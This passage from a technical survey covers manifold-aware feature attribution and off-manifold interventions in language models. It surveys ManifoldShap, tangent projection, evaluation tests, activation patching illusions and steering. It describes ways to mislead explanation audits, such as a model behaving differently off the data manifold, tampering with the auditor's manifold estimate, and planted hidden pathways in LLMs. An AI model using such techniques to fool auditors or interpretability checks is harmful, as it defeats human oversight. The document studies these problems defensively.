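$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X\in\mathcal{Z}\big].$$

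The calculation is simple when one intervenes only on the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do. One splices records together as for marginal values, discards every splice outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and averages the model's output over the rest. $\mathcal{Z}$ can be the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, or a region found by a classifier that separates real records from altered ones.

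The worked case gives the following attributions for $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1,1)$ when the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9 and the region contains a fixed share of the data. The density-weighted values are scaled to sum to 1.

| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ManifoldShap, 99.9% of the data | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap, 99% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
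| ManifoldShap, 90% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Density-weighted | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The unused feature gets credit because the method discards some spliced inputs. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, the region containing 99.9 percent of the data excludes any $x_1$ below −0.66, which raises the average output to 0.41. A smaller region or a stronger correlation excludes more values of $x_1$. At a correlation of 0.99, the unused feature gets 0.47 with the 99 percent region and 0.495 under conditional values. Taufiq and colleagues observed this convergence toward conditional values in their experiments and call it a failure mode.

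ManifoldShap keeps linearity. Its attributions add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X\in\mathcal{Z}]$, the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its average output inside the region. Symmetry holds if the model, the density and the region all treat two features alike. Taufiq and colleagues prove that unused features get zero credit if the region is a box, with a separate range for each feature. But if two thermometers always agree, a box that contains the realistic readings $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ also contains the unrealistic readings $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

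They defend the loss of this property by noting that a model is indistinguishable within $\mathcal{Z}$ from a version that outputs zero outside it. If the boundary of $\mathcal{Z}$ depends on a feature, so does this version, and they argue that giving that feature no credit would be misleading. Frye and colleagues make a similar argument for conditional values.

In return, the method has a robustness guarantee. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, then $v(S)$ differs by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ elsewhere, because it is an average over inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$. Each Shapley value averages differences between two such numbers, so it changes by at most $2\delta$. Under Yeh and colleagues' condition, the difference between the models times the density is at most $\delta$, so $v(S)$ differs by at most $\delta/\epsilon$ when $\mathcal{Z}$ is the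 region with density above $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ brings the attributions closer to the marginal ones but weakens this guarantee.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that marginal, conditional and density-weighted values lack the former kind of guarantee if $\mathcal{Z}$ leaves out any real data. For conditional values, this matters only because of rare real inputs. If a model's output changes by 1,000 for one applicant in 1,000, the average output changes by 1. ManifoldShap avoids this by ignoring that applicant, so it can't explain the decision about her, because its definition requires the explained input to lie in $\mathcal{Z}$.

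They also show that no other robust method of this kind draws its inputs from a distribution closer to the marginal one in total variation distance. However, ManifoldShap's distribution isn't the only one that is this close. Any distribution supported on $\mathcal{Z}$ whose density there is at least the marginal density is equally close.

Their main artificial test used $f(x) = x_1$, with the correlation set to 0.85 and the region meant to contain 99.9 percent of the data. They then added $5x_2$ to the model outside the region, which left its error on the data at zero. For 500 inputs, they counted how often the unused feature got more credit than the used one.

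| Method | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the original model, the share was over 30 percent with conditional values and about 20 percent with density weighting. ManifoldShap did best on the manipulated model. The robustness theorem implies that its values should not have changed, so the rise from 4 to 10 percent presumably comes from errors in estimating the region or from sampling. ManifoldShap tolerates poor density estimates because it uses them only to determine which side of a threshold an input is on. With 50 correlated features, it gave the top rank to the feature the model used for about 80 percent of inputs, whether the density estimate was poor or exact. Density weighting did so for 10 to 18 percent, and for 13 percent with the exact density.

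These tests treat the original model's marginal values as correct. This is reasonable for finding out which features a model uses, but a defender of conditional values would not accept it as a neutral standard.

In their tests on real data, Taufiq and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, but made the harmless columns strongly correlated with race. Marginal, conditional and density-weighted values all ranked one of these columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and gave these columns no credit.

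That result seems better than the impossibility argument should allow. In the COMPAS test, the artificial columns are 1 for about 90 percent of Black defendants and 0 for everyone else. A region that followed the data closely would exclude a defendant who isn't Black but has a 1 in such a column. ManifoldShap would then have to split the credit between race and the column, as conditional values do. It seems to have avoided this only because the classifier that defined the region included such records. The attack also used the same region as the defence. An attacker who chose a different region could change the model inside $\mathcal{Z}$, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

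For features that are exactly equal, $\mathcal{Z}$ can't be the data manifold itself, because random splices would land on it with probability zero. $\mathcal{Z}$ has to include some unrealistic inputs, and someone has to decide which. Taufiq and colleagues allow any region where the model's behaviour matters to the user. An engineer worried about a drifting thermometer could include readings that disagree by up to three degrees, while an auditor who suspects manipulation could exclude them.

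## Estimating the manifold and testing whether explanations improve

ManifoldShap requires a region $\mathcal{Z}$, a projected gradient requires tangent directions, and a conditional Shapley value requires a distribution. A second model estimates these, and its errors carry over into the explanation. This problem has not come up in the loan example so far, because the tax equation gives the plane of real applicants exactly.

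### A plane tilted by one degree

Suppose an auditor has to estimate that plane from data, and her estimate is off by an angle $\theta$. If $g_{\text{off}}$ is the off-manifold part of the model's gradient, the projection now lets through a vector of length

$$\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert\,\sin\theta .$$

For the bank's manipulated model, $g_{\text{off}}$ has length of about 1077. A one-degree tilt therefore adds an error of $1077 \times 0.0175 \approx 19$, about 21 times the true gender weight of 0.9. The direction of the tilt determines which features this error affects.

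| Estimated plane | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 88% |
| Tax rate of 42% instead of 40% | 0.9 | −17.2 | −7.2 | 4% |
| Tax rate of 38% instead of 40% | 0.9 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 4% |
| Men pay 0.02 too much, women 0.02 too little | −17.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 98% |
| Men pay 0.02 too little, women 0.02 too much | 19.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 98% |

If the auditor gets the tax rate wrong by two percentage points, the bank's disguise works again, even after she projects the gradient. If she wrongly finds that men pay slightly more tax than women with the same income, she concludes that the bank favours women. To keep the error below 0.9, she must estimate the plane to within 0.05 degrees, or the tax rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

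Random noise in the tax records is less dangerous to her than these numbers suggest, because it also limits the bank. If taxes scatter around the 40 percent line with standard deviation $s$, a multiplier of $\lambda$ adds noise of size $\lambda s$ to every applicant's score. An auditor who fits a line to $n$ applicants gets the tax rate wrong by about $s/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of income. The error in her explanation is therefore about

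$$\frac{\lambda s}{\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

If the bank tolerates score noise of 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.2$, 100 applicants reduce this error to 0.05.

Curvature gives the bank more room. Under a progressive tax, the bank can put the exact tax formula into the added term, so real applicants' scores stay the same for any multiplier. If a woman has a marginal tax rate of 40 percent and her nearest neighbours in the data all earn more than she does, up to an income where the marginal rate is 44 percent, a line fitted to these neighbours has a slope of about 42 percent. The angle between this line and the true tangent at her income is the one-degree error from the table.

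Errors in the estimated tangent space matter much less when nobody has manipulated the network. On the generated digits, the off-manifold part of an ordinary gradient was about three times as long as the tangent part, so the estimated tangent space would have to tilt by about 19 degrees before the resulting error could be as large as the tangent part.

### Too few neighbours, or the wrong dimension

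The usual way to estimate a tangent plane is to fit it to all data points within some radius. For a suitable radius, *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) proves that the largest error over all $n$ data points is at most proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/d}.$$

The error here is the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated planes, the same quantity as $\sin\theta$ above. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as much data. That is four times as much for a two-dimensional surface and about a billion times for the 30 dimensions Anders and colleagues chose for MNIST and FashionMNIST. The error on real data may be smaller than this upper bound.

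So many dimensions are a problem because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. If 60,000 points are spread evenly over a 30-dimensional cube, a smaller cube containing 200 of them must have sides $(1/300)^{1/30} \approx 0.83$ times as long as those of the whole cube, so these "neighbours" span most of the data's range in every dimension. In two dimensions, the sides would be only 0.06 times as long.

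A smaller radius doesn't solve this, because it contains too few points to average out the noise. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) calculates the error as a function of the neighbourhood's size, the noise and the curvature, which makes it possible to choose the best size at each point, though some error remains. Recent tests of such estimators still use simple shapes. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026), for instance, measures tangent errors on a noisy torus with up to 10,000 points, which provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for photographs.

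The auditor also has to choose the dimension $d$. If her estimated space is too small but lies within the true tangent space, the guarantee against manipulation still holds, because the explanation depends only on slopes along the data, though it omits some of them. If the space is too large, it includes off-manifold directions, and the manipulator can put all the weight there. In the loan example, $d = 3$ would mean no projection. With $d = 1$, the best-fitting line through all the applicants runs along the gender axis, where the data vary most, and income disappears from the explanation.

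Anders and colleagues chose the manifold's dimension by reconstruction quality, which favours directions in which images vary a lot and can miss small but realistic changes. They also used one dimension for a whole dataset, although the diffusion-model estimates for the digits 1 and 9 differ by more than a factor of two. Where pieces of different dimension come close together, an image's neighbours may belong to more than one piece. The fitted plane then includes directions that are realistic for the neighbours but not for the image.

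### Blurred decoders and misleading densities

Autoencoders avoid the search for neighbours but introduce other errors. If an autoencoder has too few latent dimensions, its reconstructions lose fine texture. Its decoder then has no tangent directions for texture, so projection removes texture from the explanation even if the classifier depends on it. More latent dimensions make the images sharper, but Bordt and colleagues point out that the best variational autoencoders at the time needed almost as many latent dimensions as there are pixels. With as many latent dimensions as pixels, every direction can be tangent, in which case projection changes nothing.

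The CIFAR-10 autoencoders of Anders and colleagues raise a further difficulty because they are VQ-VAEs, which round each latent vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Training therefore evaluates the decoder only at the listed codes, but the tangent directions come from its derivatives, which describe how its output changes between those codes. As a result, training constrains the decoder's derivatives less than its outputs, much like the classifier's off-manifold gradient.

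Density models have a different weakness. They can assign high density to an input that is very unlike typical data, so methods that accept any input above a density threshold will accept it. One of the regions that Taufiq and colleagues propose for ManifoldShap uses such a threshold. Suppose an image has 784 pixels whose values are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The image with every pixel at its average has the highest density, about $e^{392}$ times that of a typical image, but the chance that a random image lies within even half the usual distance of it is less than one in $10^{100}$. Any density threshold that accepts typical images also accepts this one. Explanations that fill in missing pixels with their average value therefore increase the image's density under this model as they fill in more pixels.

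The density in this example is correct, but a badly chosen density model adds further errors. If an auditor fits a single bell curve to the gender codes 1 and −1, the curve peaks at 0, a code that no applicant has.

### Who supplies the estimate

A company that controls the manifold estimate can use these errors deliberately. Under the progressive tax, the bank could produce the one-degree tilt by withholding the records of applicants who earn less than the woman in question, without falsifying any records or changing the model.

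Nobody seems to have published an attack on an estimated tangent space. Anders and colleagues attacked projected explanations by manipulating the model and left the projection alone. But related attacks have worked. Laberge and colleagues reduced a sensitive feature's Shapley value by choosing the reference records, and Yeh and colleagues did so by fine-tuning the surrogate that estimates conditional averages. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) sorts the ten most common attacks on explanations by whether they change the data, the model or both. A corrupted surrogate or decoder fits this scheme poorly because it is neither the data nor the model being explained. An auditor who wants to rely on a manifold-aware method should therefore fit this second model herself, using data the company didn't select.

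### Tests that delete features

Even with a good estimate of the manifold, researchers still have to check whether the explanations have improved, most commonly with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test overwrites the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the model's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the model's score, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still describes this as common practice, and subtracts one area from the other to get a single measure.

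Both tests feed the model unrealistic inputs, so they can favour the explanations that manifold-aware methods are meant to correct. For the woman with an income of 0.5, setting her taxes to zero changes the score from the bank's manipulated model by 200. Setting her income to zero changes it by 200.05, and setting her gender code to zero changes it by 0.9. The test therefore favours the attribution that hides gender over the projected one that reveals it. It correctly measures how the model responds to overwritten entries, but no applicant will ever have an income of 0.5 and no taxes.

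*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) found the same problem in models built like those of Slack and colleagues, which discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on unrealistic inputs. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well.) The paper examines PGI and PGU, which measure how much the prediction changes when the features an explanation calls important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU) are perturbed. The models were designed to mislead LIME and SHAP, and they misled these measures too. An auditor who used PGI to check a SHAP explanation would therefore be relying on two methods with the same weakness. The paper proposes AXE, which instead evaluates explanations on the data manifold.

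The results of these tests also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises attributions for the insertion score and then examines the computation inside the network. It reports that even black images without content can produce high confidence. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM can outperform the best real methods on existing measures.

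Random noise causes a similar problem in the stability tests that Kiourti and colleagues criticise. In one of their examples, the model correctly classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies of an image after noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 was added.

### Retraining after removal

The ROAR benchmark deals with unrealistic inputs by training a new network on them. To show why this matters, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour:

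| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, retrained | 63.53% |

Almost all of the collapse without retraining came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information.

They tested 18 attribution methods on three photograph collections, training five networks for each condition. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared attributions over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the attributions across those copies, clearly beat it. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single attribution.

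ROAR measures whether a new network can do without the removed pixels, which differs from whether the original network used them. Hooker and colleagues' own artificial data illustrate the difference. Each record has 16 features, and only the first four contain information about the label:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

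The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, and $\eta$ is strong noise that all 16 features share. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative features first, following what they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until all twelve were gone. They conclude that retraining gives the correct result.

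That is right about the data but not about the original model. A least-squares model generally weights the twelve features because they help it cancel the shared noise, as the microphone that records only the hum does. Without retraining, accuracy falls at least partly because the model has lost features it uses. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four features that remain.

Redundancy creates another difficulty, because removing one of two pixels that carry the same information doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy. Neighbouring pixels are usually redundant, so the remaining pixels can fill the gaps when an attribution marks scattered pixels, but not when it marks a solid patch. This probably explains why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias linked to the blurriness of attributions, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a variant that needs less computation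 because it fills in pixels from their surroundings instead of retraining. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing a method's heat maps brought its ROAR result on CIFAR-10 up to that of two methods with naturally smooth maps.

Projection through a blurry decoder also produces smooth maps, so it could do better on ROAR without describing the network any better. In a benchmark by Bordt and colleagues, a ranking computed from the tangent space without any network beat every attribution, which is consistent with this concern.

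### Training the model for missing features

A test of an explanation for a text classifier might keep only the words that the explanation ranks as most important. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues (2021) argue that the model's response to such incomplete texts depends in unintended ways on its built-in tendencies and random starting weights, which affects both the explanations and the scores meant to evaluate them.

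For example, a deletion test ranks the first thermometer higher in the model with trained weights $(0.8, 0.2)$ and the second higher in the model with trained weights $(0.2, 0.8)$. The rankings differ only because the two models started from different weights.

Hase and colleagues propose showing the model incomplete inputs during training. In the thermometer example, suppose both readings are expressed as deviations from the average temperature, with 0 representing a missing reading. The model is trained to output $x$ for each of the inputs $(x,x)$, $(x,0)$ and $(0,x)$. If all three are equally common, least squares gives the weights $(2/3, 2/3)$ whatever the starting weights, so a deletion test now assigns both thermometers the same importance. But the model also overestimates deviations by a third when both readings are present, because no linear model can fit all three cases, though a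 more flexible network could.

Unlike with ROAR, people then test the same model they use. The scores show which features that model needs when others are missing, a situation it has learned to handle. However, as with adversarial training, the remedy has to be applied before deployment.

### Data with a known answer

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because their creator knows which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates three kinds of tables, in which the label depends on the features linearly, nonlinearly through a few of them, or through interactions. Among other things, it measures the share of an attribution that goes to pure noise features. The paper's method, which filters attributions using the covariance of the model's gradients, has the lowest share on every artificial dataset. This method uses information from the model, not the data manifold, so the result doesn't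 show whether manifold-aware methods are better.

Such a benchmark tests whether an attribution recovers the features that generated the label. If the network has learned something else, a faithful attribution would look wrong. When features are correlated, the benchmark's creator must also decide whether an unused feature deserves credit for the information it carries, and that decision favours either marginal or conditional values.

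### Comparisons by people without a method to promote

Most of the evidence for tangent-space projection, Manifold IG and ManifoldShap comes from the people who proposed them. No independent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare these methods with their plain counterparts on the same models.

The closest test is by Martino and Tschiatschek, who compared Manifold IG and other methods with their own. But they also have a method to promote, and their result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the path near the data. The studies of conditional Shapley values are more useful on this point, although they compare estimators with one another. When Olsen and Christensen report a lower error, they mean a better estimate of the conditional value function, which someone who prefers marginal values wouldn't count as a better explanation.

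*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) asked human analysts to judge several kinds of Shapley values. The analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws each missing feature independently from its own distribution, which produces even more unrealistic records than ordinary marginal Shapley values do. A clear explanation isn't necessarily accurate, but the ratings give reason to doubt that manifold-aware explanations are easier to understand. In Bordt and colleagues' study, by contrast, students preferred heat maps closer to the tangent space. A heat map that follows the outlines of a digit is easy to read, whereas a table that attributes the effect of income to taxes needs further explanation.

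Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. A comparison could be more conclusive if it used data from a known manifold and a model with a known formula, testing the model with and without an off-manifold manipulation. Researchers could then give each method the same imperfect estimate of the manifold and gradually make that estimate worse, to find how accurate it has to be before a manifold-aware method does better than a plain one.

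## Off-manifold directions inside language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called an activation, is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Real text produces activations in only part of this space. Training does little to constrain what the later layers do with activations outside that part, just as it leaves a classifier's off-manifold derivatives unconstrained.

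Researchers often test an explanation by changing an activation and watching the output. The most common test is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as three runs of the model. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third run repeats the second, but with the activation at one layer and token copied from the first. If the model now outputs "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the output. Steering instead adds a vector to an activation to push the output in a chosen direction. The vector can be, for example, the difference between the average activations for two concepts.

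A patch that replaces a whole activation inserts one that real text has produced, but many patches replace only part of an activation, and the resulting mixture may be one that no text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside. The paper proves that trying every such combination will produce points outside the natural shape unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Marginal Shapley values have the same problem when they combine parts of two people's records.

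### A direction that only seems to matter

Researchers can also patch along a single direction. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations in the first two runs and $v$ is a vector of length one, the patched activation is

$$a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v .$$

If this changes the output as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model uses $v$ to represent the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Let $u$ be a direction that varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers. Let $e$ be a perpendicular direction that is constant on real data but would affect the output if it changed. Now patch along $v = (u+e)/\sqrt2$. The two runs differ only along $u$, by $\Delta = u\cdot a_A - u\cdot a_B$, so the patch adds

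$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e .$$

The first term has no effect on the output. The second changes it by moving the activation along $e$, a direction in which the activation never varies on real data. Patching along either $u$ or $e$ alone would have no effect, because the later layers do not respond to $u$ and the two runs have the same value along $e$.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third number plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The first unit corresponds to $u$ and the second to $e$. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along $(u+e)/\sqrt2$ changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $1+2\times2 = 5$, as if the direction carried the input, although the network's output normally comes from the third unit.

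The patched activation $(3,2,1)$ is off the line of natural activations $(x,0,x)$, but this alone doesn't make the patch misleading. Patching the correct unit, the third, gives $(1,0,5)$, which is also off the line and slightly farther from it, at a distance of 2.8 compared with 2.4.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model has to complete sentences that mention two people, one of them twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives some milk to someone. The correct completion is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had traced how the model does this task. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect whether the repeated name came first or second. They pass this information through the residual stream, a running total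 for each token to which every layer adds its output. Heads in later layers then use it to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block that transforms each token's activation separately, lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the name's position. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output in the desired way. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 0 percent means the patch has no effect on average, and a reduction above 100 percent means it reverses the preference.

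| What the patch replaces | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, the ignored part is what the output weights map to zero. These weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that has no effect on three of the name-copying heads.

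The MLP direction's effect comes mostly from its ignored part, and replacing the MLP's whole activation doesn't reduce the preference. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This result is their best evidence, because random weights can't contain anything the model has learned about names. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

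In the larger GPT2-XL, they found directions that changed the model's answers to factual prompts, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction. This helps explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that didn't seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often have an ignored part too. A test that removes this part can therefore reject a good explanation.

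Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the correct one. Its direction is $(0,0,1)$, and the part of it that affects the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect is left.

That loss comes from the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one before patching along it. In this example, rescaling removes the loss completely and returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the toy network's output. The toy network therefore can't be used to check whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, so the test can distinguish between candidates there.

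Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only about 4 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can also be large when the patch has little effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the preference for that name falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually carry a signal together, and that three components with this much effect would change the answer. For the factual prompts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues doubt that such a direction would work for any others.

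The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, patching in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in 70 percent of cases, while patching in the MLP did so in 4 percent. The groups disagree about what a successful patch means. The MLP direction has a modest effect on the output, but the experiment with random weights is a good reason not to count it as part of how GPT-2 finds the name in ordinary text.

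Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of a true explanation. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and a patch along one direction would separate them. They consider this unlikely, since the two signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

### Does distance from natural activations matter?

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. The first adds the difference between two classes' average activations to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few learned features. The third is a version of DAS. All three produced activations that were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

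They call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural activations leave silent. A small network illustrates the difference. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive, and its third unit computes

$$\max(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4,\;0).$$

The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The third unit is inactive for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, moves both B activations into class A. For the first B activation, the entire score comes from the third unit, so the patch works through a pathway that the network never uses. For the second, the score comes from a unit that also responds to a natural class A activation. Both changed activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance doesn't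 distinguish the two cases.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found the same problem in real language models. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had relied on them.

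They then checked whether distance from the natural activations identified these cases. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Successes through a hidden pathway therefore tended to be closer to the natural activations than genuine successes. A plausible reason is that a small change in the activations can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism needs a larger one. DAS was also good at finding the added pathways. In the three versions where the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways.

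Liu and Chen propose testing later layers instead. Their test limits each unit there to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. It worked well when a pathway pushed units outside that range, scoring between 0.82 and 1.00. When only the combination of values was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

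In models without added pathways, at most 0.8 percent of the successes of standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen also tested a restricted version of DAS that is barred from using the direction the ordinary search finds. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on subject–verb agreement (49 of 154 in one setting) depended on such activity. Liu and Chen call these successes only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true one. The low figure for standard interventions is also little evidence against unusual combinations of normal values, because the test caught at most 2.6 percent of those that Liu and Chen planted.

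Researchers can also train an intervention to stay close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues modified DAS to penalize departures from them, which reduced the departures without losing accuracy, but they warn that hidden pathways may remain even when departures are smaller.

### A curve that counts characters

Steering raises a related problem when a concept's natural activations lie on a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a curve in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

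They averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, partly like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. A linear formula still predicted the count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the representation is a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart on a straight line, while giving each count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. A rippling curve separates the counts using only a few.

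They also tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened predictions of line breaks but hardly affected other predictions. In another test, they took a line with 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for its count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

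### Steering along a curve

That substitution jumps from one point on the curve to another. Ordinary steering can also stop partway, and a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. If the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre, 0.78 of the radius from the nearest point on the circle. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

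Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compare the two paths. Linear steering from $h_0$ to $h_1$ uses the points $(1-t)h_0 + t h_1$. Manifold steering uses

$$s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big),$$

where $s$ is a curve fitted to natural activations and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two endpoints along it. The language model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

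Along the curve, the model's probability moved through the days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by fitting a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities and adding up the distance from that curve along each path.

| Task | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
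| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer on average. Some of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for the days in between, which should produce natural answers. Both methods end at essentially the same point, so the advantage is limited to the intermediate steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit ($R^2$) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. But the search could use only 32 of the dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, and the comparison left out directions in which the curve barely extends. The result doesn't rule out activations far from the curve that produce the same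 outputs. Moving away from the curve in any direction that has no effect on later layers would produce some.

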